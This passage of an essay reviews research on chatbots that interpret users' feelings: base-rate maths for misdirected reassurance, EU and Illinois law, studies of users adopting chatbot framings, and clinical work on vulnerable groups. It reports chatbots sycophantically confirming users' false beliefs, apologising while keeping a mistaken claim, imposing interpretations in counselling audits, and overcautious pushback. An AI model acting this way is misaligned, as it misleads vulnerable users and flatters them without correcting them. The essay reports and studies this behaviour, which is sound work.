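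Anthropic also tried making Claude Haiku 4.5 push back more. Haiku corrected course in 37% of older conversations that might have become too agreeable, compared with 10% for Opus 4.5. But Anthropic found that Haiku's pushback could feel excessive to users, and it reduced how much Opus pushed back.

### Why most reassurances can be misdirected

Distress is uncommon in everyday chats, so even a chatbot that is good at detecting it can comfort many more people who are fine than people who aren't. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations and the user is distressed in 10 of them. If it detects distress in 90% of those 10 and wrongly detects it in 5% of the other 990, it will comfort 9 people who are distressed and, on average, 49.5 who aren't. About 85% of its reassurances will be false alarms.

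The detector correctly classifies 95% of the people who are not distressed, but they outnumber the distressed by 99 to 1. In general, if p is the share of conversations with distress, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of reassurances that go to people who are not distressed is f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]. For false alarms to make up less than half of the reassurances in this example, f would have to be below about 0.9%.

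The true rate of distress depends on who the users are and what counts as distress. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) cites Anthropic's report that 3% of conversations with Claude were emotional or therapeutic. Even if all of those involved distress, which is unlikely, 64% of the reassurances in the example would still be misdirected.

Psychosis and mania are much rarer. OpenAI has reported that 0.07% of users send messages suggesting either, a figure that *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* disputes as at least ten times too low. If a chatbot detected 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, about 94% of its warnings would go to people with neither condition. If the true figure is ten times higher, 61% would. This calculation treats each user as one case, but it suggests why many of the people Claude warned could be well even if Claude were fairly good at spotting illness.

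A stricter detector would wrongly comfort fewer people but miss more who are distressed. Suppose it catches only 60% of distress but raises false alarms in 1% of other conversations. The number of people wrongly comforted drops from about 50 to 10, while the number of distressed people missed rises from one to four. Most people would accept many unnecessary reassurances to prevent one suicide, so the 5.5 for every distressed person reached in the original example seem well worth accepting.

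But that assumes the reassurance helps the people who need it and only briefly irritates the others, and neither is certain. Telling someone "You're not broken" is unlikely to save their life. Some users may come to believe what a chatbot implies about them, and others are especially vulnerable to a wrong reading. *Position* (2025), a paper about health advice from language models, objects to the argument that overcaution does the least harm overall, because it treats the distress that overcautious replies cause vulnerable people as acceptable for the sake of protecting everyone else.

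Developers can also require different amounts of evidence for different responses. Anthropic uses a separate, small AI model to scan conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm, and its app shows a banner with helplines when the model detects them. A novelist who sees the banner while writing a death scene can ignore it, and it doesn't say how she feels, so it makes sense to show it on fairly weak evidence. A remark about the user's feelings needs better evidence, or should at least be phrased as a question, although users don't always answer a tentative guess honestly.

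### European and Illinois law

The European Union's AI Act's rules on emotion recognition hardly apply to typed conversation. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about their bodies or physical behaviour, such as face, voice or pulse. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use such data and give the analysis of written text as an example of what it doesn't cover.

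A chatbot that guesses from a typed question that someone feels broken is therefore not an emotion recognition system under the Act, even if the person's employer provides it. The skin-conductance sensor that labelled people "stressed" probably would be. A voice chat system that inferred sadness from a trembling voice would also meet the definition, but one that used only a transcript of the words would not. The Act's preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so detecting tiredness from a yawn would not make a chatbot an emotion recognition system.

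Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, enacted in August 2025, covers text as well as speech but applies only to therapy. It bans offering or advertising therapy in the state, including therapy by AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or use it to detect clients' emotions or mental states. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

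The Illinois law would clearly apply to a company that sold residents an "AI therapist", but it is less clear whether it covers general-purpose chatbots. The law defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health, but it exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, and OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a therapist. If someone in Chicago asks ChatGPT about dating and it replies that they aren't broken, that is probably not therapy in the legal sense. A therapist there would probably be breaking the law, though, if they pasted a client's messages into ChatGPT and asked what the client was feeling.

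## Whether users take over a chatbot's account of their feelings

The people who complained about ChatGPT and Claude had noticed that the chatbot was wrong about them. Users who came to believe the chatbot would have had no reason to complain. To find them, researchers need to know how users describe themselves before, during and after their conversations.

### Eight sessions with Ernie Bot

Fan and Liu (2025), in *Co-Constructing Meaning with Large Language Models*, followed 16 adults in China who reported mild to moderate distress. Twice a week for four weeks, each participant talked for 15 to 30 minutes with Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, about anything they chose. The researchers had set it up to be supportive and to encourage reflection. Participants also kept a diary, and the researchers interviewed them before the first session and two weeks after the last.

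Participants gradually came to sound more like the bot. The overlap between their wording and the bot's rose from 14.8% in the first week to 31.6% in the fourth, and they referred to its earlier statements more often (3.3 times on average, up from 1.2). At first, most only called its suggestions interesting or new. By the third week, several were trying them, for instance by thinking of their difficulties as "manageable steps". In the last week, a quarter of participants wrote that the bot had given them a new way to see a problem, such as treating a conflict at work as a chance to practise being assertive.

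Scores on a questionnaire about finding meaning in difficult experiences rose from 23.8 to 28.4 (d = 0.76), and positive emotion words rose from 2.3% to 3.5% of what participants typed. Participants also rated their mood from 1 to 10 before and after sessions, but Fan and Liu don't report those ratings. The paper's claim that mood improved therefore depends on participants' diaries and interviews.

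In Fan and Liu's study of 16 people, participants who thought the bot was more empathic tended to use more of its wording (r = 0.44). Fan and Liu report a p-value of 0.04, but the usual two-sided test gives about 0.09. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.77, so there may be no relationship. If there is one, people may borrow words from a bot that seems to understand them, or a bot may seem more understanding to people who already talk like it.

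Some participants doubted that the bot understood anyone. One described it as "a digital prompt that helps me articulate ideas" and didn't believe it had empathy. A few found its sympathy formulaic. Another participant knew that phrases such as "I hear you" came from a script, but added that "part of me wanted to believe it understood". Such doubts are different from rejecting a particular statement about one's feelings, and the paper has no example of a participant telling the bot that it had misread them.

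### Why shared wording isn't belief

Two people who discuss the same problem for a month will start to share vocabulary. Chatbots also repeat their users' words. If a participant wrote that she was "drained" and Ernie Bot repeated it, her next use of the word might count as overlap, even though she introduced it. Fan and Liu don't explain how they dealt with this.

Users might repeat a phrase from the bot because it is convenient, not because they believe it. Helena, the patient who disagreed with her therapist about exercise, took up the therapist's idea and developed it in her own words while privately thinking it was false. A count of shared words would have wrongly suggested that she had been persuaded. The diaries and interviews are better evidence because participants were no longer talking to the bot. One participant who was unsure about their career was still considering new possibilities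 at the final interview, but they had adopted a habit of looking at problems from another angle, not necessarily a claim about their feelings.

The study also had no control group. People often volunteer for this kind of research when they are feeling low, and many would feel better a month later anyway. Keeping a diary may help too. One participant credited typing out worries every week, which "forced me to organize my thoughts". To find out what Ernie Bot contributed, Fan and Liu would have needed a second group who wrote just as much without its replies.

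No one checked whether the bot's readings were right, either. Suppose it suggested to a participant that she was putting off a job application because she feared rejection. Accepting that explanation might give her an insight, or it might give her a false belief about herself if she simply didn't want the job. The overlap in wording would be the same in both cases. By the third and fourth weeks, some diary entries mentioned "understanding the root causes better". Ernie Bot had no information about these causes except what participants had typed. It may have helped them work out the real causes or supplied merely plausible ones.

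### Belief and authority in Claude conversations

A much larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that users had come to believe something false. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model rated the rest for several kinds of risk, from none to severe. One was the risk that Claude would distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. The larger model also looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user writing "you've opened my eyes".

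| What the model looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted on Claude's words against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |

About one conversation in 2,100 contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Sharma and colleagues think the true figure is probably higher, because they could see only one conversation at a time and many people never say they have been convinced. But the model rating the conversations could also be wrong about which beliefs were false, since it had only the user's side. Its ratings were within one level of human raters' over 95% of the time, but on the four-level scale, one level separates moderate from severe.

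About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of conversations about software.

In most of the risky conversations, the false belief began as a user's own suspicion or hope. Claude agreed with it, sometimes emphatically ("CONFIRMED"), and the user then built on it. This is good evidence that a chatbot can strengthen an existing belief, but weaker evidence that it can plant a new one, as the therapist in the funeral example did when he told a relieved woman that she was furious.

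The most common subject of these distortions was other people's thoughts and feelings, though users' beliefs about themselves were also common. The client in the funeral example might ask Claude why her sister stayed away. If Claude answered that her sister resented her, it would be interpreting the feelings of someone who wasn't there to correct it.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for users who treated Claude as an authority. Most often, these users treated it as an expert or mentor. In some milder cases, they told it "you know better than me". In severe cases, which were rare, they called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. Among conversations with at least a moderate risk, signs of actual harm were more common when users gave Claude more authority or were more attached to it.

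This fits the sensor experiment, in which some people trusted a device over their own judgement. But the association may be partly an effect of the method, because the model could count only people who said they were convinced. Someone who tells Claude "you know better than me" is also the kind of person who says when they've been convinced. A more reserved user might change her mind just as much without saying so.

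*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the "reasoning" many chatbots display before they answer can also give them authority by making them look like careful thinkers, even when the displayed steps don't match how the model produced its answer. The paper argues for this but has no data on whether people defer more when they see such steps.

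Developers are unlikely to discover the problem from users' ratings. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, for instance after sending a message it had drafted. Some of these users wrote, "It wasn't me." People can regret a message once they see the reply, but they may never get such a clear sign that a belief about their own feelings is wrong.

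### People who ask a chatbot to explain them

Many chatbot users ask for interpretations, which therapists usually offer unasked. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) distinguish between asking an AI for a verdict and asking it for help in reaching one. A user who writes "Why do I keep procrastinating?" is asking for a verdict, whereas one who writes "List common reasons for procrastination" is left to decide which reasons apply. In two public collections of chatbot prompts, personal questions or requests made up 18% of one and 38% of the other. In more than 90% of the prompts about what to believe about oneself or others, users asked for a verdict.

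Cheng and colleagues studied how individuals' habits change by asking people to upload their chat histories to a tool that labelled each message. The 52 people who did so had sent 140,834 messages between December 2022 and August 2026. For the same person, the odds that a personal question asked the chatbot to interpret a person or a situation rose by 76% a year. At that rate, a share of 10% one year would become about 16% the next. The number of messages asking for any kind of verdict more than doubled each year.

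These figures include questions about other people, such as whether a text message means that someone is upset. They leave out messages that make no request, such as "I am feeling sad", so they don't measure how often people receive an interpretation they didn't ask for. The donors were also unusually heavy users. Of the 932 people who started the survey, only 139 met the conditions, which included regularly using a chatbot for personal matters.

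The tool then showed donors a summary of their own use. Of 52 donors, 35 expressed surprise, and only 12 had correctly named their most frequent kind of request beforehand. While 25 thought they used AI about the right amount, 23 said they used it more than they would like. Asked what they would change, 19 said they wanted to rely less on AI's verdicts. One wrote, "I kind of felt a little gross" about having asked for answers more often than for help. Another explained the habit by saying, "I doubt myself a LOT". The self-doubt that leads someone like her to ask the chatbot may also keep her from trusting her own sense that its answer is wrong.

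Each summary was itself an AI's account of a donor, and 51 of the 52 donors accepted theirs as accurate. When Cheng and colleagues tested the AI's labels for individual messages, they matched each of two human experts' labels a little under three-quarters of the time. The summaries could still have been close, since errors in both directions partly cancel out, and donors could check examples from their own chats. But many donors changed their view of their own behaviour within minutes because of the summary. Their acceptance is weak evidence that the summaries were right, for the same reason that a client's "yes" is weak evidence for a therapist's interpretation.

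Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 520 people discussed a personal decision with a partner introduced as either an AI or another participant. People asked for a verdict in 20.0% of their messages to the supposed AI and 11.1% of their messages to the supposed human. Both partners were AI models, but the "human" was instructed to act like a person, so its style may explain some of the difference. Most of the extra requests were for decisions, not interpretations of feelings.

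### "Putting words in my mouth"

Many people object when they see that an AI has rewritten their feelings. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrote each account in a more constructive light, in the first person, as if the participant had written it. The sessions took place in the summer of 2024.

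| Average change after reading the rewritten account | Change | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | −0.61 | 1–5 |
| Intensity of emotion | −1.39 | 1–10 |
| Text fits the person I want to be | +0.61 | 1–5 |
| Text fits who I am now | −1.29 | 1–5 |
| Text feels like mine | −1.93 | 1–5 |

On average, participants felt better after reading an account that seemed less like their own. If they had felt better only because they believed the new version, their ratings of how they felt and how much the account seemed like their own should have risen together. Some may have found the account comforting without adopting it. However, the study had no comparison group, so negative feelings could have faded just because time had passed since people wrote about their stress.

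Participants often objected to the AI speaking as if it were them. "Right now, it feels like it's putting words in my mouth," one said, adding that suggestions would be fine from a voice that didn't pretend to be theirs. Another asked, "Why are you trying to be me?" A woman who had described her worry in detail found that the AI had smoothed over the "jagged parts" and given her story a happy ending. A man whose visa kept him from visiting his family dismissed a line about finding ways to stay connected as "empty talk".

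Participants could highlight, delete or change the text, and some did so to correct misreadings. One edited a passage about spending five hours with someone and explained that the AI had "interpreted some stuff that I wrote wrongly". Another objected to the words "I commit" because they sounded more certain than the participant felt.

The same first-person wording made other participants more receptive. Some said it felt natural or seemed to come from themselves. One woman hadn't thought about the benefits of a past relationship until the AI used the word "beneficial", which she found helped her reflect. Another participant was impressed by the word "often", which captured a grey area that an unqualified statement would have missed. Both may have gained insight, but a wrong word that seemed apt might have been just as persuasive.

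This study probably overstates how readily people object to chatbots in everyday use. Yang and colleagues gave participants editing tools, sat with them on a video call and asked what they thought of each change. Participants had also just written their own version, so they could compare the two. Someone who types a few words into ChatGPT has no version of their own to compare with the reply, and nobody asks them whether the reply is right.

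### How chatbots respond to disagreement

A user who does object depends on the chatbot to take the correction seriously. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models by having simulated users dispute their answers, with challenges ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". The questions were requests for facts, explanations or advice in fields such as health, law and history. Another AI model classified the 32,340 replies.

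The models affirmed the user, such as by apologising or praising the objection, in 85% of replies. But they kept their original claim in 65%, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with a different one in only 1.5%. They apologised in a third of replies, and in 59% of those they kept the original claim unchanged.

Human raters often disagreed about whether a model had kept a claim or softened it, so the 65% is approximate. The split between keeping a claim in some form (about 83%) and giving it up (about 17%) is more reliable. Models also varied a great deal. GPT-5.2 gave up its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small, older DeepSeek model did so in 40%.

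A chatbot is often right to keep a claim that a user disputes, and it should politely do so if a user insists that London isn't the capital of the United Kingdom. But a user who says "I'm not angry" usually has better evidence than the chatbot does. If it replied, "You're right, I'm sorry. It's understandable that this anger is hard to face," it would be repeating its mistake while apologising for it. Repair in therapy depends on the therapist acknowledging the problem, which this reply would only appear to do.

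Alnasser and colleagues didn't test claims about users' feelings, and models may drop such claims more easily. Their simulated users also gave no reasons for objecting, whereas a real person might explain that she was glad her sister stayed away. Simply giving in is also a fault, because a chatbot that agrees she is angry when she says so, and then agrees she is relieved when she changes her mind, can't help her work out which is true.

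### Audits of AI counselling

Counsellors who examined AI counselling found cases where chatbots imposed interpretations on users. For the Brown University study *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (2025), Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues spent 18 months observing seven trained peer counsellors who wrote instructions for chatbots to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy. The counsellors tested these on themselves in 110 sessions. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed another 27 sessions, which the researchers had simulated from real transcripts. The researchers drew up a list of 15 ethical violations from both groups' comments.

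Several of the violations involve emotional interpretation. Chatbots lectured users and offered solutions without first asking about their situation. One chatbot repeatedly classified completely different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking", much like the cognitive therapists who kept returning to distorted thoughts while their clients objected. The researchers list "gaslighting" as a separate violation, meaning that a chatbot wrongly connected users' thoughts and behaviour, sometimes suggesting that users had caused their own problems. A chatbot told one counsellor that their own actions were contributing to their mental health issues.

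That last claim may have been true. Cognitive behavioural therapy is based on the assumption that what people do can keep them unhappy, and a human therapist might have made the same suggestion after a few sessions. But the chatbot made it with too little evidence. The counsellors reported that such replies could leave a user isolated and confused.

The psychologists also criticised chatbots for agreeing too much. When one simulated client said she felt that her father wished she had never been born, the chatbot called this "a very significant pain" and a heavy burden. All three psychologists thought it was reinforcing an unhealthy belief. They had read more of the conversation and may have been right, but the quoted reply mostly restates what the client said and calls it a feeling, as a reflection in therapy would. Either way, the psychologists' reaction shows that a reply can reflect a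 client's feelings accurately and still seem to endorse her account of what caused them.

One peer counsellor often noticed errors by the chatbot but felt "knowledgeable enough" to redirect it. Users without a counsellor's training may not recognise a poor interpretation, or may assume that this is what therapy is like.

*New study* (2025), Brown University's announcement of the research, describes chatbots as "systematically" violating ethical standards. The study found problems across several models, but it doesn't report how often they occurred, and the reviewers were experts who knew what to look for. The models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, are now old. In the simulated sessions, the chatbot replied to lines that a real client had written to a human counsellor. That client never saw the chatbot's replies, so these sessions can't show whether anyone would have believed them.

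Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, tested chatbots in longer conversations, using an AI model to play users who became more emotional and harder to deal with. Replies that didn't suit the user's emotional state were one of three main types of failure, and failures became more likely as emotions escalated. If real conversations are similar, chatbots may misread people most often when those people are most upset. But the simulated users escalated on a schedule, whatever the chatbot said, while a real person might have calmed down after a good reply or given up after a bad one.

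### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people come to believe a chatbot's label for their feelings when the label is deliberately wrong. The sensor experiment tested labels, but its device couldn't hold a conversation.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a personal issue with a chatbot instructed to treat their conduct as reasonable and morally acceptable. As the title indicates, warning people about the chatbot changed how they saw it but not how much it influenced them. If the same is true when a chatbot interprets people's feelings, a notice that "AI can make mistakes" would do little to stop them adopting a wrong interpretation. But people may resist being told "you're furious" more than being told they behaved well, because it is usually less welcome.

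Even a wrong label might help by prompting people to reflect on themselves. Cheng and colleagues mention a study in which users found that an AI system's inferences about them had this effect whether or not the inferences were accurate. The same thing happens when a client answers a therapist's wrong guess with "No, I was glad, actually."

An experiment could measure how often people react in each way. Participants would describe a recent event and privately rate how strongly they had felt each emotion on a list. The chatbot would then attribute to them, at random, an emotion they had rated high, one they had rated low, or none. Their replies would show whether they objected. They would privately rate the same emotions again after the chat and a week later. Someone who agreed in the chat but kept her original ratings would have been deferring, while a lasting change in her ratings would suggest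 that she had adopted the chatbot's account.

Researchers would need much larger groups than the sensor experiment had, with about 175 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. They would also have to choose minor events, such as an irritating journey, and tell participants afterwards that some labels were wrong. Telling them might not fully undo the effect, since the students in Valins's heartbeat study kept their new preferences after he explained the trick.

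## Who is most at risk from a wrong reading

An experiment on wrong labels would mainly show how the average participant reacts, but some people are probably much easier to harm. Other people may misread them more often. They may struggle to compare a label with what they feel, or to reject it even when they know it is wrong. Some have had their feelings dismissed so often that another mistake hurts them more. Researchers have measured some of these factors, while others are conjecture or clinical theory, which therapists build from their work with patients. Even the measurements usually cover a single step, such as how often strangers misjudge someone, and don't show whether the person was harmed.

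### People whom others misread more often

Psychologists used to attribute misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people to autistic people's difficulty in reading others. In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued that the difficulty is mutual, and called it the double empathy problem.

In 2016, Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues tested the neglected half of this claim, how well non-autistic people read autistic people. They filmed autistic and non-autistic people reacting to one of four events, such as a joke or a compliment, and asked non-autistic viewers to guess which event it was. The viewers guessed correctly more often for the non-autistic people. They rated the autistic people's reactions as equally expressive for three of the four events, so their difficulty came from not knowing how to interpret those reactions rather than from the reactions being weaker.

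That difference in how often strangers misread people was measured with viewers who saw short clips and had to name an event, not a feeling. A therapist also hears what his client says and can learn over months what her flat voice means. Autistic people are also not misunderstood about everything. In 2025 Catherine Crompton and colleagues found that information passed along mixed chains of autistic and non-autistic people about as well as along chains of only one group. Autistic clients plausibly hear more wrong statements about their feelings in therapy, and therapists plausibly often mistake a flat account of good news for sadness, but this is conjecture.

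Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady pooled studies of emotion recognition across cultures in 2002 and found that people everywhere did better than chance, but did best with members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. The gap was smaller between groups that had more contact. People from majority groups were worse at judging minorities' emotions than minorities were at judging theirs, which puts minority clients at a disadvantage wherever most therapists belong to the majority. But many of these studies used posed faces or recorded voices, so they don't measure how well a therapist understands a client who is explaining her feelings. They also don't cover misunderstandings that arise when she speaks a second language and says "depressed" because she doesn't know the word "disappointed".

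Even a chatbot that sees only text can misread users' feelings by making assumptions about who is typing. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models associated anger with male characters and distress with female ones. If a chatbot applied the same stereotype to its users, it might give an angry woman more comfort than she wanted and a distressed man advice on controlling his temper. The effect of this stereotype on how users see their own feelings is still conjecture.

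### People who struggle to check a label

The client in the funeral example could reject "You're furious with her" because she knew she was relieved. Someone with alexithymia, difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings, might know only that she had slept well and that her shoulders no longer ached. Neither fact rules out anger, so she might accept "furious" because it gives her an answer.

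Alexithymia varies in degree and is particularly common among autistic people. A 2019 meta-analysis by Emma Kinnaird and colleagues found it in about half of autistic people, compared with about 5% of non-autistic people. Others misread autistic people more often, and many autistic people may also have a less clear sense of their own feelings to check a reading against.

Most studies measure alexithymia, or difficulty identifying one's own feelings, with a questionnaire. This can work because someone can know that she is often confused about her feelings without knowing what they are. It is less clear how she responds to a wrong label. She may accept it because nothing she notices contradicts it, or she may say that she doesn't know. We can only guess which response is more common.

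A client with alexithymia may need help finding a word for what she feels, so therapists can't solve this problem by never suggesting one. Offering several ("angry, relieved, a bit of both, something else?") would at least let her compare them, and the therapist wouldn't have to pretend to know which was right.

### Bateman and Fonagy's warning

The most developed argument that telling people what they feel can harm them concerns borderline personality disorder. People with this condition have unstable moods, relationships and self-images, and often harm themselves. Anthony Bateman and Peter Fonagy developed mentalization-based treatment for it. Mentalizing means making sense of oneself and others in terms of thoughts, feelings and wishes.

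Everyone sometimes loses the ability to understand their own and other people's thoughts and feelings, for instance during a furious argument. Bateman and Fonagy (2013), in *Mentalization-Based Treatment*, argue that people with borderline personality disorder lose it more often and take longer to recover it, especially in close relationships. These patients may quickly become attached to a therapist and trust him too much, then turn hostile when he disappoints them. Therapy can therefore trigger the loss of this ability, which makes it harder for them to benefit from treatment.

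To use an interpretation, a patient has to compare the therapist's view of her feelings with her own. She can't do this if she has no steady sense of what she feels at that moment. In their 2006 account of harm from therapy, Bateman and Fonagy described such a patient as either accepting the therapist's view uncritically or rejecting it wholesale.

Their 2013 paper describes uncritical acceptance in more detail. A therapist says, "You must be feeling hurt," to show sympathy. A patient who is thinking clearly takes this as a guess, but a confused patient takes it as a fact about herself and agrees. She may then talk about being hurt without feeling it, a state that Bateman and Fonagy call pretend mode. She has stopped trying to find out what she does feel. Because she agrees with him and talks about her emotions, the therapist has good reason to think the session is going well.

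Rejecting an interpretation entirely is easier to notice, but it can also do harm. A therapist may be right that a patient is hurt but wrong about why. If she could compare his reading with her own, she would keep the first part and correct the second. Otherwise, she may reject both and decide that he has never understood her.

A patient might also be studying her therapist while he interprets her feelings. *'Rich' and 'poor' in mentalizing* describes evidence that people with borderline personality disorder can be unusually sensitive to other people's emotions, and may build detailed but overconfident accounts of what others think. If so, a patient with the disorder might notice impatience in her therapist's voice, conclude that he wants her to be over something, and agree when he suggests that she is.

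Bateman and Fonagy recommend asking before suggesting. The therapist starts with "What is it that you feel about that?" He suggests a feeling only if the patient struggles, and then in words that are plainly about himself, such as "If it were me, I would feel…". He says when something is unclear to him and admits when he has misunderstood. Bateman and Fonagy insist that this isn't feigned ignorance, because the therapist still has views and tells the patient when they differ from hers.

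They illustrate the approach with a 26-year-old woman who had repeatedly attempted suicide and came to her first interview with a baseball cap pulled over her face. She opened a later session by saying she was blank and had nothing to say. Her therapist asked what it was like to sit there with him and have nothing in her mind, rather than telling her why she was blank. She said it was uncomfortable. When she later refused to say more about a problem in her therapy group, he pointed out that he had just been looking at her in silence. She told him his silence made her nervous. He apologised and reminded her that she hated people looking at her, as she had said at the first interview.

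The therapist also didn't make an obvious link to the woman's past. She was afraid that he would side with her group therapist against her. Years earlier, when she had tried to tell her mother that her mother's boyfriend was abusing her, her mother hadn't believed her and had grown closer to the boyfriend. Bateman and Fonagy advise against such links because they can imply that a patient's complaint isn't really about the present. Here, the group therapist may have been letting another patient dominate the group.

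All this is clinical theory. As of 2013, two randomised trials supported the treatment, both run by its developers. In the first, 44 patients received either the new treatment in a day hospital or the usual care. Both groups improved, but patients given the new treatment improved significantly more, and many of the benefits remained eight years later. In 2018, a Dutch trial by Elisabeth Laurenssen and colleagues found that the day-hospital version was no better than other specialist treatment.

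Even the favourable trials of mentalization-based treatment can't show that "you must feel" does harm, because patients get individual sessions, group sessions and a crisis plan, any of which could explain why they improved. Bateman and Fonagy write only that some of the success may come from avoiding harmful remarks. In *Treatment of borderline personality disorder*, a letter responding to their earlier article, Mountain (2006) also treats their account of harm from therapy as a hypothesis.

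Interpretations may still help fragile patients. In the Norwegian trial, patients with poor relationship histories seemed to gain the most from a few per session. This is closer to Bateman and Fonagy's position than it looks, because their therapists do discuss the patient's relationship with them, but not while she is too upset to think about it.

### People who find it hard to refuse

Children learn many of their words for feelings from adults who tell them what they feel ("you're tired", "that didn't hurt"). Maggie Bruck and colleagues tested how far such remarks could change five-year-olds' reports of a vaccination. Soon after the injection, the researchers told some children that it hadn't hurt much, told others that it had, and gave the rest a neutral comment. A week later, the three groups gave similar accounts. About a year after the injection, the researchers interviewed the children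 several more times and repeatedly told some of them how brave they had been. These children then reported less crying and less pain than children who had heard neutral comments.

A study published in 1995 found that an adult's remark could change a child's account of how an injection had felt. The remark had no such effect while the memory was fresh, but it did when the memory was old and the adult kept repeating it. Some of the children may only have been saying what the interviewer seemed to want. Either way, a therapist who asked such a child about the injection would have got a misleading answer.

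The result from five-year-olds may not apply to adolescents, who remember and reason better. Adolescents are often in therapy because a parent or school sent them, which could make it harder for them to contradict the therapist, or could make them more eager to.

Adults also differ in how easily they give in to leading questions and pressure. In the 1980s the forensic psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson designed a test of this for people questioned by police. The person hears a short story and answers 20 questions about it, 15 of them misleading. The examiner then firmly tells the person that they have made mistakes and asks all the questions again. One score counts the misleading questions the person accepted the first time, and another counts the answers they changed under pressure.

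The second score may matter more in therapy. A client might reject "You're furious with her" and then give in when her therapist asks whether she is sure. Gudjonsson also distinguished suggestible people, who come to believe what the questioner implies and so are at risk of adoption, from compliant people, who go along with it to avoid trouble and so are at risk of deference. However, his test covers details in a story, and a person who is easily confused about those may still be certain that she isn't angry.

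Some people with intellectual disabilities habitually answer yes, which interviewers can detect by asking opposite questions. Carol Sigelman and colleagues reported in 1981 that many of the people they interviewed would agree with two opposite statements. Someone might say yes to "Are you usually happy?" and later yes to "Are you usually sad?" A therapist or chatbot that asked only the second question would record the person as sad.

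In 1996, Mark Rapley and Charles Antaki studied recorded interviews and argued that what looks like a habit of agreeing often comes from how the interviewer behaves. Interviewers rephrased or repeated questions after getting a good answer, and the person reasonably took this to mean that the answer was wrong. Someone may also say yes because the question was too complicated. Researchers have measured the inconsistent answers but disagree about their cause. A therapist can ask for an example ("What happened the last time you were sad?"), which can't be answered with just a yes.

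### People whose feelings others have dismissed before

Past experiences may also make people react more strongly to a wrong reading. Adults had hit one woman in the Norwegian study of eating disorders when she protested as a child, and a therapist's rebuke still felt to her like a punch. An article from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy explains such reactions with the theory that a child whose caregivers harm her learns not to trust what people tell her. As an adult, she may want reassurance but reject it, misunderstand it or suspect a hostile motive when it comes. Therapists may call her hard to reach, although her distrust was a sensible adaptation to the home she grew up in.

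This distrust could protect her from accepting a wrong interpretation, but it would also lead her to reject correct ones. For her, the main danger of a misreading is that it confirms what she already expected of therapists. She may leave and be slower to try another therapist.

Some experimental evidence suggests that dismissing a feeling makes people feel worse for a while. In 2011, Chad Shenk and Alan Fruzzetti gave students stressful mental arithmetic and either accepted or questioned the feelings they described. Students whose feelings were questioned reported more negative emotion and had higher heart rates and skin conductance than those whose feelings were accepted. But this shows an effect on students in general. The idea that people whose feelings have often been dismissed react more strongly comes from clinical theory, and how much more strongly is conjecture.

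People may use a psychiatric diagnosis to explain away ordinary feelings. When a woman with bipolar disorder is annoyed about a lost prescription, her family may wonder whether she is becoming manic. If a chatbot then asks the same thing because she has been typing quickly at midnight, it will seem to be taking their side. The chatbot could be right, and early signs of mania are worth catching. She would probably mind less if it asked how she had been sleeping before it suggested a reason for her mood.

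### A survey of lasting harm from therapy

The largest study to compare groups of patients, published by Mike Crawford and colleagues in 2016, took place in the National Health Service in England and Wales. In 2012 and 2013, they sent questionnaires to 76,950 adults who were having therapy for anxiety or depression or had recently finished it. One question was whether people had experienced "lasting bad effects from the treatment". The team chose the word "lasting" after interviewing patients, who distinguished long-term harm from the upset that therapy often causes at the time.

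About 5% agreed, or one person in 20. Another 7.7% weren't sure. The rate was higher in several minority groups:

| Group | Reported lasting bad effects | Share | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 649 of 13,134 | 5% | 1 (comparison) |
| Asian | 41 of 348 | 12% | 2.07 (1.34–3.18) |
| Black | 16 of 159 | 10% | 2.50 (1.41–4.42) |
| Mixed ethnicity | 17 of 219 | 8% | 1.54 (0.88–2.70) |
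| Chinese or other | 19 of 144 | 13% | 3.30 (1.93–5.63) |
| Heterosexual | 632 of 12,874 | 5% | 1 (comparison) |
| Lesbian or gay | 23 of 365 | 6% | 1.31 (0.84–2.05) |
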